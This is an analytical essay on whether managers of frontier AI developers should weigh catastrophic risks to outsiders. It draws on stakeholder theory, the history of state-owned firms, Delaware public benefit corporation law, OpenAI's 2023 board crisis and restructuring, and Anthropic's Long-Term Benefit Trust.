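The limit will sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose the model would also help laboratories prepare vaccines against natural epidemics, and that on the best estimates this would save more lives than the release endangered. The managers would still have to withhold it. A defender of the limit can say that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them, which is why a company may not test a vaccine on unwilling people even if the results would save many others. The limit also guards against bad estimates, because the people who would calculate the number of lives saved stand to gain from the release and are likely to overestimate it.

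Managers can apply a limit on catastrophic risk without much balancing if the line is clear and someone with the authority to draw it has done so. When the law is missing, both conditions are likely to be unmet. Only the extreme cases remain easy. A developer whose model reliably guided amateurs through making a pathogen would not need to know the exact threshold, because any defensible threshold would forbid the release.

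### When restraint helps a less careful rival

Managers who accept the limit may still object that keeping to it is pointless if a competitor does not. According to Endörfer and Larue, Heath concedes in his 2014 book that if only one firm followed his rules, it "would be quickly eliminated from the marketplace." Rauterberg thinks the company's owners would act even before competitors drove it out of business. He imagines ExxonMobil voluntarily raising its prices to cover the damage from carbon emissions, which a British government review had put at $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Its share price would plummet, and the shareholders, or whoever bought the shares cheaply, would soon replace the managers. He allows that managers have a little leeway. A frontier developer with few competitors may have more than most, but probably not enough to give up its best product year after year.

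Heath replies that a rival's misconduct can excuse a manager for doing the same but never makes it permissible. A surgeon who performs unnecessary operations puts no pressure on other surgeons to do so, whereas an athlete who takes steroids makes it hard for the rest to win without them. An athlete who gives in to that pressure deserves some sympathy, but he has still cheated, and a good sport would accept defeat instead.

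People can use this to judge how much to blame the manager, but it does not help her decide what to do if holding back would make an epidemic more likely. Managers with this worry may sincerely believe that a careful company protects the world by staying ahead of careless ones.

Holding back a model raises the total risk only if a rival's risk then grows by more than the model would have added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's model would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe and its rival's would add 5 in 100,000. If both release, the total is about 6 in 100,000. If the careful developer holds back, some of its customers and researchers move to the rival, which can then afford to build something more powerful. Restraint still lowers the total if this raises the rival's figure to 5.5, but increases it if the figure reaches 7.

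Managers cannot observe any of these figures, and they have a large financial interest in believing that the rival's would grow a lot. Each rival can make the same argument about the others. If four developers all think of themselves as the careful one, all four will release. A company that makes an exception to its limit whenever it expects a competitor to be worse is again weighing the interests itself, which it still has no authority to do.

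The argument would not have justified adding lead to paprika. A maker who refused to add it might have lost her customers to makers who did, so that the same people ate the same poison, but she still had no right to poison them herself. The comparison is imperfect, because her leaving the market could not have made the other makers' paprika more dangerous. But it suggests that a developer needs a better reason than its rival's behaviour to create a danger itself.

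Companies could avoid the problem if they all held back together. Rauterberg reads Heath as hinting that managers who deal with one another repeatedly may come to trust one another enough to agree not to exploit a particular market failure. Doctors, for example, have professional standards that cost them money, and most people trust them not to prescribe the most expensive treatment just because they can. Rauterberg answers that such agreements are unstable, as cartels are, because each member gains by breaking the agreement, and less scrupulous firms will enter the market if the members keep it.

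The second danger is smaller in frontier AI, where a newcomer would need a great deal of money and computing power. The first may be greater, since a developer could train a forbidden model without its competitors noticing. Competition law adds a further difficulty because it exists to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete, and an official might struggle to tell an agreement to delay dangerous products from one to keep prices up. Companies might therefore need a public authority's approval even for voluntary restraint.

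### Waiting for a public body

A developer that holds a model back until a public body authorises it does not have to choose the acceptable level of risk. It still needs some kind of limit to decide which models are risky enough to need permission, but mistakes about this are easier to correct. If it submits a harmless model for review, its customers wait a few months for nothing, whereas if it releases a dangerous one by mistake, it may never be able to undo the damage. A rough limit may therefore be good enough for deciding what to submit, even if it would be a poor basis for deciding what to release.

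Waiting harms outsiders too. Patients who would have had the cancer drug two years sooner may die before it arrives, and they didn't agree to the delay any more than the farmer agreed to the risk of an epidemic. A developer that waits is therefore still responsible for the result. It can reduce the harm by submitting only the models that do badly in its tests and by giving officials everything they need to decide quickly.

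There may also be no agency with the power to approve or refuse a release, in which case a developer that insisted on permission would have to wait until the legislature created one. If no official had seen the model's test results, neither the government's silence nor a president's general reluctance to add guardrails would amount to consent. The developer could send the government its results and promise to wait six months for an answer before releasing the model. This seems fair if the model's harms could be repaired later, but it would also let a company release a model that might start an epidemic because an understaffed office hadn't replied.

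Even if Washington gave a clear answer, its mandate would be only partial, because the farmer did not elect that government. And the developer's competitors could keep selling their own models throughout the review.

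## What happened when managers were given several masters

Governments have previously given managers the job of weighing the public's interests. For some decades after the Second World War, many governments owned airlines, railways, mines and car makers, and expected them to do more than make money. In their 2004 article on stakeholder theory and public management, Heath and Norman use the history of these firms to judge how stakeholder governance might work. More recently, researchers have studied private companies whose leaders promised to look after groups other than shareholders, or were legally allowed to.

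### State-owned firms

Post-war governments told state-owned firms to keep people in work, serve poor regions, hold prices down and protect the environment. Each aim was sensible, but Heath and Norman point out that a manager who failed at one could excuse the failure by pointing to another. For example, the managers of a railway that lost money could say they had been protecting jobs.

Suppose a state airline loses $50 million. Its president says that flights to remote towns cost $30 million, and that keeping open a repair base the government wanted cost the other $20 million. If the true figures are $15 million and $10 million, bad management accounts for half the loss. The minister can't easily find this out, because the airline itself estimates what it would have spent without these obligations.

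Heath and Norman explain such failures partly by the multitask problem, since a minister can count the jobs at a steelworks but will find it much harder to tell whether it is helping its region to develop. They also point out that a state firm had several principals, or people entitled to tell it what to do. At a state airline, the transport minister might want flights to a remote town, the industry minister might want the airline to buy aircraft built in her constituency, and the finance minister might want smaller losses. Almost anything the airline's president does will please one of them, and one ally in the cabinet may be enough to keep the job. This can happen even if every aim can be measured perfectly. A company that answered equally to its workers, customers and neighbours would give its managers the same opportunity to keep their jobs by pleasing one group.

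Governments eventually gave up on these mandates. Canadian National, the state railway, went back to commercial goals in 1974, and the Air Canada Act of 1978 did the same for the national airline. A companion article, *What can the Stakeholder Theory Learn from Enron?* (Norman 2004), describes how both conservative and socialist governments sold off state firms in the 1980s and 1990s. People could compare state airlines and car makers with private ones, and the state firms often looked inefficient. Long strikes at state monopolies also annoyed the public. Socialist governments had good reason to want public ownership to succeed, so it is hard to attribute the retreat to ideology alone. Norman concludes that if managers had to serve all stakeholders equally, it might be almost impossible to hold them accountable to anyone.

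### Whose failure was it?

State firms had other handicaps besides their many aims. Taxpayers usually covered their losses, and many had no competitors. In 1980 the economists Douglas Caves and Laurits Christensen compared the productivity of state-owned Canadian National and its private rival, Canadian Pacific, over the post-war decades. They found no evidence that the state railway did worse, and concluded that state firms tend to be inefficient because they lack competition, rather than because the state owns them. This result is awkward for Heath and Norman, who use Canadian National as an example. A firm with a strong competitor may be able to carry some public obligations without becoming wasteful. But productivity measures how much a railway produces from its labour, fuel and equipment, and is a poor guide to whether it struck the right balance between jobs, fares and remote towns.

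The history also raises a problem for leaving the balancing to public bodies. The ministers who set these mandates had the public authority that managers lack. They could have told the railway how large a loss was acceptable for each job it saved, but they generally left the managers to work it out. Politicians have good reasons to be vague, since anyone who names a price for a job will annoy both those who think it too high and those who think it too low. If ministers wouldn't decide how to weigh jobs against losses for a railway, they might not decide how to weigh the benefits and risks of an AI model that could speed up the development of a cancer drug and slightly raise the chance of an epidemic.

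A defender of public regulation can reply that governments gave up only one way of pursuing these aims. They could still openly pay an airline to fly to a remote town, tax pollution, or pass a safety law. Voters can see the price of an open $15 million subsidy, and the airline can no longer blame the route for a $30 million loss. In Norman's account, however, many people on the left turned to regulation when nationalisation lost its appeal, and in time found that hard to win too, partly because governments feared putting their own industries at a disadvantage in world markets. Activists then began to press companies to restrain themselves voluntarily, so some of the demand for stakeholder governance came from people who might have preferred a law.

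Regulators can also have several masters. Until the mid-1970s the American Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the work between two agencies after critics complained that the tasks conflicted. An AI agency that had to protect the public and keep the country ahead of its rivals would be in the same position. It could defend approving a dangerous model by saying that it had been protecting the national lead. The history of state firms is therefore a reason to give a safety regulator one main job and leave industrial policy to somebody else.

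Heath and Norman also record calls for public ownership of industries whose externalities could be catastrophic, such as nuclear power. A state that owned a frontier AI developer could stop a release without passing a law, and no shareholder would profit from skipping a test. But ministers would also want other things from the company, including military uses and a lead over other countries, and the government would be inspecting itself. Chernobyl was a state-owned power station, and its staff were still under pressure to produce. In April 1986 they put off a safety test for hours because the grid controller in Kyiv wanted the electricity, and the night shift that eventually ran the test was poorly prepared for it.

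### One target or several

The effect of having several objectives can also be tested in private firms, where ministers are not involved. Cools and van Praag (2001), in *Meerdere doelstellingen is geen doelstelling* ("several objectives is no objective"), listed every objective in the annual reports of the eighty or so largest Dutch companies for 1993 and 1997. Some were vague, such as contributing to a better environment, and others were exact, such as raising the return on invested capital by 15 per cent a year. In 1997 the average report contained 21 objectives, only 1.9 of which had a number attached.

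Cools and van Praag then compared the companies' share returns, allowing for size, exposure to market risk and ratio of book value to market value. In both years, companies that published exactly one quantified target had higher returns than the rest. The estimated difference was 0.09, apparently nine percentage points. Cools and van Praag think several targets let managers hide poor results. A chief executive who misses two of six targets can tell shareholders that she comfortably met the other four, much as the president of the state airline could. Jensen cited the research as the first formal test of his claim that multiple objectives handicap firms.

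The result depends on a small number of companies, since only 17 published exactly one quantified target in 1993 and 20 in 1997. The causation may also run the other way. A company that is doing well can easily commit itself to a single profit target, while one in trouble may add targets until it finds some that it can meet. The two economists did write to the finance directors to check whether companies used the published targets internally. Of the 47 per cent who replied, 69 per cent were at companies that used exactly the same objectives internally.

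The more serious limitation for the dispute about stakeholders is that only about 4 per cent of the quantified targets in 1997 concerned them. Half were accounting measures such as profit, and 38 per cent concerned growth, so most of the companies with several targets were pursuing profit and growth together, as in Jensen's example of profit and market share. The study supports his claim that managers need a single measure of success, but it hardly tests what happens when they have to balance profit against the welfare of workers or neighbours.

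The number of vague objectives in a company's annual report apparently made no difference to shareholder returns. The objectives may have been good for business, but it is at least as likely that nobody acted on them. Cools and van Praag think that people inside the company cannot be held to such objectives, and neither could anybody outside it.

### What directors asked for when they sold the company

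When a company is for sale, its directors can bargain with the buyer over the price and other terms, such as job guarantees or a promise to keep a factory open. More than thirty American states have constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider the interests of people other than shareholders when they decide on a sale. According to a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020), lawmakers assumed that employees, customers and suppliers could not protect themselves well enough through their contracts with the company.

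The statutes differ in which groups they name. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) reviewed the 32 in force at the end of 2019. Employees and customers appear in 31 of them, suppliers in 28, and creditors and local communities in 22 each. Only 13 mention society and only two mention the environment, though 14 also let directors consider any other factor. Bebchuk and Tallarita find that the statutes mostly leave directors to decide questions such as whether to consider residents of faraway countries. A director in one of those 14 states could probably consider the Bolivian farmer, but would not be obliged to.

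*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examines how directors used this freedom in more than a hundred sales to private equity buyers over two decades, all in states with constituency statutes. Private equity firms buy companies to resell them at a profit, and their purchases often put jobs and supply contracts at risk, so directors who cared about employees and suppliers had good reason to bargain for them. The paper reports that directors obtained gains for shareholders, executives and themselves, but generally negotiated no protection for anyone else. A small minority of the deals did include some protection, but it was mostly cosmetic. ProMarket's *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargained* (2020) adds that the people it was meant to help had no right to enforce it, so a town's residents, for example, could not sue if a buyer broke a promise to keep the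 head office there.

Bebchuk and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that directors had no incentive to protect other groups beyond what served the shareholders. This seems right, but the sample may exaggerate the problem, because it leaves out any board that turned down a private equity offer to protect its workers. Directors who are selling the company are also about to leave it, so they have less to fear from angry employees than directors who are staying. The study is therefore better evidence of how directors behave when they won't face the consequences than of how they run a company from day to day. An AI developer's managers might be in a similar position when they release a model whose harm could appear years later, or never be traced to it.

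### Would a duty do better than a permission?

In a reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita's *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, the economist Colin Mayer argued that the difficulty of balancing interests is no reason to reject stakeholder governance, because leaders often have to make hard choices without clear answers. Hospital managers, for example, choose between cancer patients and premature babies every time they draw up a budget. Bebchuk and Tallarita answer that they raised the difficulty to show that everything depends on the discretion of corporate leaders, not as a reason to reject the idea. They say its supporters should first ask how leaders are likely to use that discretion.

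Mayer and the jurist Leo Strine want to require directors to weigh other groups' interests, not merely allow it. They expect such a duty to change what directors regard as normal, even if courts seldom enforce it. This is plausible, since many people obey laws that nobody checks. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that directors' pay and careers would still reward them for serving shareholders, and that outsiders could hardly tell whether a director had tried in good faith to strike a fair balance. They report that in the study of company sales, directors who had to consider stakeholders behaved no differently from those who were only allowed to. But this comparison probably rests on few sales, because Connecticut, which once had a mandatory rule, made it optional in 2010.

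A real duty would need someone to enforce it. Bebchuk and Tallarita consider letting courts review each decision on its merits, but doubt that stakeholder theorists or anyone else would want this, because judges would then do much of the balancing of interests. Heath would not object to that, since he wants public bodies to do the balancing, but judges might be poorly placed to decide how safe an AI model should be.

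### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement in which its members committed to delivering value to all stakeholders. The Wall Street Journal called it a "major philosophical shift", and other newspapers agreed. A few people were less impressed. The law professor Luca Enriques thought the commitment too generic to benefit anyone, according to Fortune (2021), and Zingales called it "a marketing ploy with no real bite."

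A company that changes its basic purpose would normally put the decision to its board of directors. To see whether companies took the statement seriously, Bebchuk and Tallarita contacted those whose chief executives had signed it and asked who had approved the decision. *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), republished by Shareholder Forum, reports that of the 48 companies that responded, one said its board had approved the decision and 47 said theirs had not. Only about three in ten companies responded, but those whose boards had approved the decision had, if anything, more reason to reply than the others.

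The two then collected more than six hundred company documents for a follow-up, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, reasoning that a real change of purpose would have to appear in them. Hinks (2021), in *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement ‘mostly for show’, says study*, reports that they found few changes pointing to a purpose that favoured stakeholders.

More charitably, many chief executives may have believed that their companies already treated workers and customers well, and signed the statement as a description of what they were doing. They would then have had no need to consult the board or rewrite anything. But workers and customers would have gained nothing from the statement in that case either.

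The Business Roundtable also said that the interests of all stakeholders are "inseparable in the long term." Bebchuk and Tallarita give a counterexample. A profitable company that already pays enough to attract good staff could raise their pay and cut its dividends, which would help employees and hurt shareholders. The conflict is starker in the earlier release example, where the developer that skips its tests avoids catastrophe in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. In those cases its shareholders are richer even in the long term, and the strangers who carried the risk get nothing in return.

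Bebchuk and Tallarita worry more that such pledges may protect executives from their own shareholders and reduce the pressure for laws. Legislators have less reason to act if they believe that companies are already looking after everyone. Bebchuk and Tallarita's studies do not measure this effect, and a pledge could also increase the pressure for laws by giving campaigners something to quote. But the risk matters a good deal for AI, because a developer that announces it is balancing humanity's interests could delay the public decision its managers should be waiting for.

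### A danger without a price

In 1932 Adolf Berle warned against giving up the rule that managers work for shareholders until someone could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else." Bartlett and Bubb (2023), in *Corporate Social Responsibility through Shareholder Governance*, think stakeholder theory has failed because it still lacks one. In America, shareholders elect the directors, and stakeholder theorists have not agreed on how to weigh the interests. The directors in the company sales had more discretion than a strict duty to shareholders would have given them, but the workers could not make them use it. This evidence therefore counts mainly against balancing that nobody can enforce.

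It doesn't follow that accountability to shareholders is enough. Norman argues that it often protects other groups too, because shareholders are the only suppliers of capital without a contract for a fixed return. They generally get what is left after the company has paid its workers, lenders and suppliers, so managers who serve shareholders well will usually have met everyone else's claims first. But the company owes the Bolivian farmer no wage or debt, so it can pay everyone it owes in full, leave a large profit for shareholders, and still have put her life at risk.

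Researchers in these studies could also measure what mattered, such as share returns, the terms of a sale or changes in a company's documents. Nobody can directly measure how much a developer's decision changed the chance of an epidemic, so even a careful study of frontier developers could compare their profits and promises without showing which of them had exposed people to more risk. A court could award damages after harm occurred, but it would have no case to hear before then.

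A director who sells a company seldom loses her livelihood when the new owner shuts a factory, but an engineered epidemic could kill an AI company's chief executive or her children. This is a weaker incentive for caution than it sounds. If a catastrophe would kill ten million of the world's eight billion people, a release that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of it raises the chief executive's own risk of death by about 1 in 8 million, which she could easily accept for a large bonus. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the release adds 1 in 10,000 to her risk, roughly an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year.

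Large investors might take more of the harm into account, because many of them own shares in thousands of companies, and a catastrophe would damage most of those companies at once. Some legal scholars therefore want managers to maximise the value of their shareholders' whole portfolios. Suppose that $20 trillion of the $100 trillion of harm in the release example would fall on other companies in these portfolios. Investors who owned a share of every company would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe in return for the developer's extra $2 billion, because at that level the expected loss is also $2 billion. This limit is far stricter than the 1 in 250 that the developer would accept on its own, but it still allows five times as much risk as someone who counted the harm to everyone would accept.

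Bartlett and Bubb doubt that this would work even for ordinary pollution. Only a small part of such harm shows up in a portfolio, and managers know little about how their business affects companies in other industries. They do know how it affects their competitors, so a manager who served the whole portfolio would mostly have a reason to compete less. Bartlett and Bubb consider that harmful, but if frontier developers are racing to release models too early, a little less competition among them might be welcome. They also doubt Hart and Zingales's proposal to let shareholders decide according to their consciences, because investors who worry about a company's effects on society are the least likely to hold its shares.

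We can't rely on share prices or courts to judge a developer's managers in time, so somebody would have to judge them on what they do before any harm occurs, such as whether they ran the tests they had promised and held back the models that failed. A target like this would be as easy to verify as the single quantified targets that Cools and van Praag recommend, and a manager who missed it could not excuse herself by pointing to other things she had done well.

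## Company law that makes AI directors do the balancing

A law in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires some directors to do the weighing that Heath would leave to public bodies. It created the public benefit corporation, the form that both OpenAI's business and Anthropic now use. The state's governor signed it on 17 July 2013, according to the law firm Foley Hoag (2016). The argument for leaving the balancing to public bodies is that managers have no mandate for it, but Delaware's legislature appears to have given them one.

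### What the statute requires

Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation, and "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". Constituency statutes only allow directors to consider outsiders. Section 365 doesn't set weights for the three interests, so a board could claim to be balancing them whether it cared almost entirely about profit or hardly at all. Jensen found the same fault in stakeholder theory.

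The statute also leaves "materially affected" undefined. In the release example, skipping the tests raises each person's risk of death, including the Bolivian farmer's, by only about 1 in 8 million. A court might well consider that immaterial and conclude that nobody is materially affected, even though the expected toll is 1,000 deaths.

American securities law has a more sensible test for what investors need to know, based on both how likely an event is and how large it would be. If directors applied that test to the world's population as a whole, the release would clearly be material. But they would then have to balance everyone's interests, as they would under the wide definition of a stakeholder.

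Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which includes the farmer in any case. But her interests can still conflict with humanity's. A model that speeds up cancer research might be good for humanity over a century but bad for her, since she may die in an epidemic and never see the drug. If directors don't count her as materially affected, they can overlook the harm to her when they weigh the total benefit to humanity.

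### Who can enforce the duty

Directors owe this duty to the company and its stockholders. Under Section 365(b), they have no duty to anyone merely because the company's conduct affects that person. They also have wide discretion. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is met if one sensible person could have approved the decision. Honest experts could disagree by a factor of ten about the risk in the release example, so a board could probably defend either answer.

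Under the statute, owning shares does not by itself create a conflict, so a director who owns them can still count as disinterested. A director with $50 million in the company's stock could therefore vote to release the model and receive the same protection as one who owned none.

Only stockholders may sue to enforce the balancing, and they need 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which made it worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two per cent of that would be $22 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, which is about 24,000 shares at that price. Stockholders may combine their holdings, so a thousand people with $2,000 each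 could bring a case.

This makes the duty easier to enforce than it first appears. A campaign group could conceivably organise such a suit, though the suit would still face the lenient test. If the group sued on the company's behalf, its members would generally need to have owned their shares when the board made the decision. People without shares have to use other law. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

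Directors must also report to stockholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them, and it need not publish the report unless the company's own rules require it.

### The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors were under a stricter duty than this when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. They sat on the board of a nonprofit that controlled the business, and they owed loyalty to its charitable purpose, so they did not have to balance that purpose against anybody's profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of law and AI, describes what happened next. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. Altman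 was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left.

Hart and Zingales expected amoral drift to come from shareholders who sell to a dirty bidder, but at OpenAI the pressure came from people the company could not work without. Many employees owned shares, and a planned share sale valued the company at $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's figure. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began to back out of buying employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Microsoft had invested billions and supplied the computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

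The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders" because they combine an owner's interest in profit with the power to cripple the company by leaving. They are stakeholders in the narrow sense, since OpenAI depended on them. The nonprofit, which lost, was supposed to act for humanity, most of whom are stakeholders only in the wide sense. Heath's objection that stakeholder management favours those who complain loudest fits this case fairly well.

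What the crisis shows about safety depends on why the board acted. One former director said that the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". But a review by the law firm WilmerHale, as OpenAI summarised it in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The employees may also have rebelled because they liked Altman or resented a board that had explained so little, and the chapter's account of what drove events is, by its own admission, speculative. It is fairly clear that a board can have full legal authority over its chief executive and be unable to use it. It is less clear whether the employees would also have rebelled over a three-month delay to a dangerous model.

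Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left, argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments should therefore regulate AI. They had a personal reason to defend what they had done, but their argument doesn't depend on their being right about Altman. If directors with no duty to make money could not keep control, directors who have to balance profit against the public interest will probably find it harder.

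### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a typical public benefit corporation and make the nonprofit a separate philanthropy. The campaign Not For Private Gain points out that this philanthropy would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. But OpenAI's nonprofit held charitable assets, and state attorneys general supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In this case Kathy Jennings, who was elected by the voters of a state of about one million people, legally represented "all of humanity".

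She and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, allowed the restructuring in October 2025 on condition that the nonprofit kept control. The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation, and it can remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors making safety and security decisions may weigh "only the Mission", and must disregard the stockholders' profits and everything else. The two officials therefore removed stockholders' interests from the balancing that the statute requires, for decisions that could endanger everyone.

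This would matter in the version of the release example that includes customers' gains. There, the gains exceed the expected harm to outsiders only if the company's $2 billion profit is included. Without it, the two are equal at $10 billion each, so the directors would have to examine their estimates much more closely.

The directors would still have a lot to weigh. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so it covers both the cancer drug and the epidemic. A director could also argue that revenue serves the mission, since it pays for research and keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. An outsider would then have trouble telling whether she valued the revenue for humanity's sake or for the stockholders'.

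The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the business's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as the directors. The memorandum provides for regular meetings with Bonta's office and annual public reports on the mission. A San Francisco court can hear disputes about the memorandum, and OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent. These terms protect the public more than the Delaware statute does, because an official who owns no shares can enforce them.

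These safeguards still have gaps. The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, but the memorandum does not say that he can veto the change, so he might have to go to court to stop it. The nonprofit's board may also give up the special shares that give it control. Only two of the nonprofit's directors had to be off the business's board within a year of the restructuring, so the nonprofit's board could still consist largely of the people it was supposed to supervise.

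Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. Its directors did try to use that control in 2023, but the conditions do not remove the pressure that defeated them. Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake in the restructured business, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), and skilled employees can still leave. A safety committee that stopped a valuable release might find, as the earlier board did, that it needed the cooperation of Microsoft and the employees.

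### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation before it sold shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before a share offering, states on its cover that the company must balance investors' financial interests with the other two interests in the statute. To help keep that balance, Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, which meant four of the seven at the time of the listing.

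The seven founders own a company that has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders' special vote ends after a transition period if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

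It is unclear who would make the trustees do their job. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue, but Anthropic's exists to serve a purpose rather than beneficiaries. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites the company's legal advisers, who say that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust's terms. Stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they have little reason to sue those who let the company release something dangerous and profitable. When the chapter appeared, the trustees served one-year terms and elected one another, so the public did not choose them.

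In its prospectus, Anthropic writes, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (quoted in the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). It also warns that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks and that its efforts to reduce them may fail. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of how directors will behave. The warning that damages from a catastrophic incident may be too large to insure is more informative, because it fits Shavell's account of injurers who cannot pay for the harm they do. In September 2026 Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, about 0.1 per cent of the $100 trillion of harm in the release example.

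No attorney general imposed conditions like OpenAI's on Anthropic, which was founded as a company and had no charitable assets to protect. The statute's ordinary balancing duty therefore appears to apply to Anthropic's safety decisions too. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that its members in October 2026 were the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. But as part of the board, the committee has the same duty to consider stockholders.

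### Would better company law be enough?

The Harvard Law Review chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, so that they would have less reason to oppose a careful board. Whoever measures safety would then control a large part of everyone's pay. Share awards also typically run for about three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. Another idea is to pay staff and suppliers in cash, which the company could raise by selling cheap debt that turns into shares if it abandons its mission. Existing owners would then lose part of their stake. It would be difficult to find enough lenders who care about the mission, given what frontier AI costs. The chapter concludes that if citizens think AI is a serious threat, they should not rely on private companies' own arrangements to deal with it.

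Leo Strine, who applied Delaware's company law as the state's chancellor and later its chief justice, reaches a similar view. He supports a duty to stakeholders, but in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) he argues for outside regulation first and turns to boardrooms only afterwards. He points out that limited liability is a human invention and argues that society must decide how the companies that benefit from it may use AI. He also rejects Norman's defence of shareholder control, which held that shareholders profit only after everyone else's legitimate claims have been met. Makers of tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol paid their shareholders for years without ever fully compensating the people they harmed.

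Strine would at first hold companies strictly liable for harm from their AI, so they would pay even if they had been careful. If a company could not pay, the claim would pass up the chain of ownership, ultimately to individual investors. This would reduce the problem of injurers who cannot pay, though no group of investors could cover $100 trillion. He would also restrict corporate political spending, because companies that help write the rules can weaken them.

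Inside the company, he wants directors who understand the technology and employees who feel free to object. He sees employees as a safeguard, while the chapter describes employees who own shares as a threat. Both may be right, because an engineer who has seen a worrying test result is often the first person able to warn the board, and may also have most of her savings in the company's stock.

### A defence of the form

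A public benefit corporation can protect directors who want to be careful. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth, so in Gadinis's view the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. A benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer. With one, an AI developer's board could turn down a rich bidder who planned to dismiss the safety staff. Hart and Zingales described this kind of takeover as a route to amoral drift.

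Outside takeovers, the benefit is smaller, because American courts already defer to directors on most business decisions if they have no conflict of interest. An ordinary board could often justify several more months of testing as good for the company's reputation. But some directors wrongly believe that they must always maximise profit, and a statute to the contrary may give them confidence. The form is also useful to a company that wants to hold back a model until a public body has ruled on it. Its directors can decide that waiting is reasonable without claiming to know the right balance for humanity, and the delay is protected by the same lenient test that would protect a reckless release.

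On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models for as long as safety required, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's legal form makes this promise easier to keep, but nobody outside the company can enforce it. The promise is reassuring if an official is urging the company to hurry, but would be less so if the pressure came from a legislature that had weighed the risks and decided differently.

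### Has the legislature delegated the balancing?

Delaware's statute disproves the claim that managers never have legal authority to weigh outsiders' interests. Heath and Jensen could accept this without giving up much, since a legislature conferred the authority and legislatures often delegate decisions. But when a legislature delegates to a safety agency, it usually says what the agency should achieve and lets people challenge its decisions in court. Delaware told directors to balance interests, an instruction as vague as those ministers once gave to state railways, and gave the people whom directors might endanger no such right to challenge their decisions. Companies also choose whether to adopt the form, so the law is closer to permission than to a public mandate.

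The conditions on OpenAI are a better example of the division of labour between states and firms. Public officials decided that stockholders' profits should not count in safety decisions, left the technical judgements to the company, and kept the right to go to court. They had this power only because OpenAI began as a charity, and would not have had it over a developer founded as an ordinary company. OpenAI's directors still have to judge how much risk is acceptable on behalf of humanity, including a farmer in Bolivia who cannot sue them and has no vote in Delaware or California.

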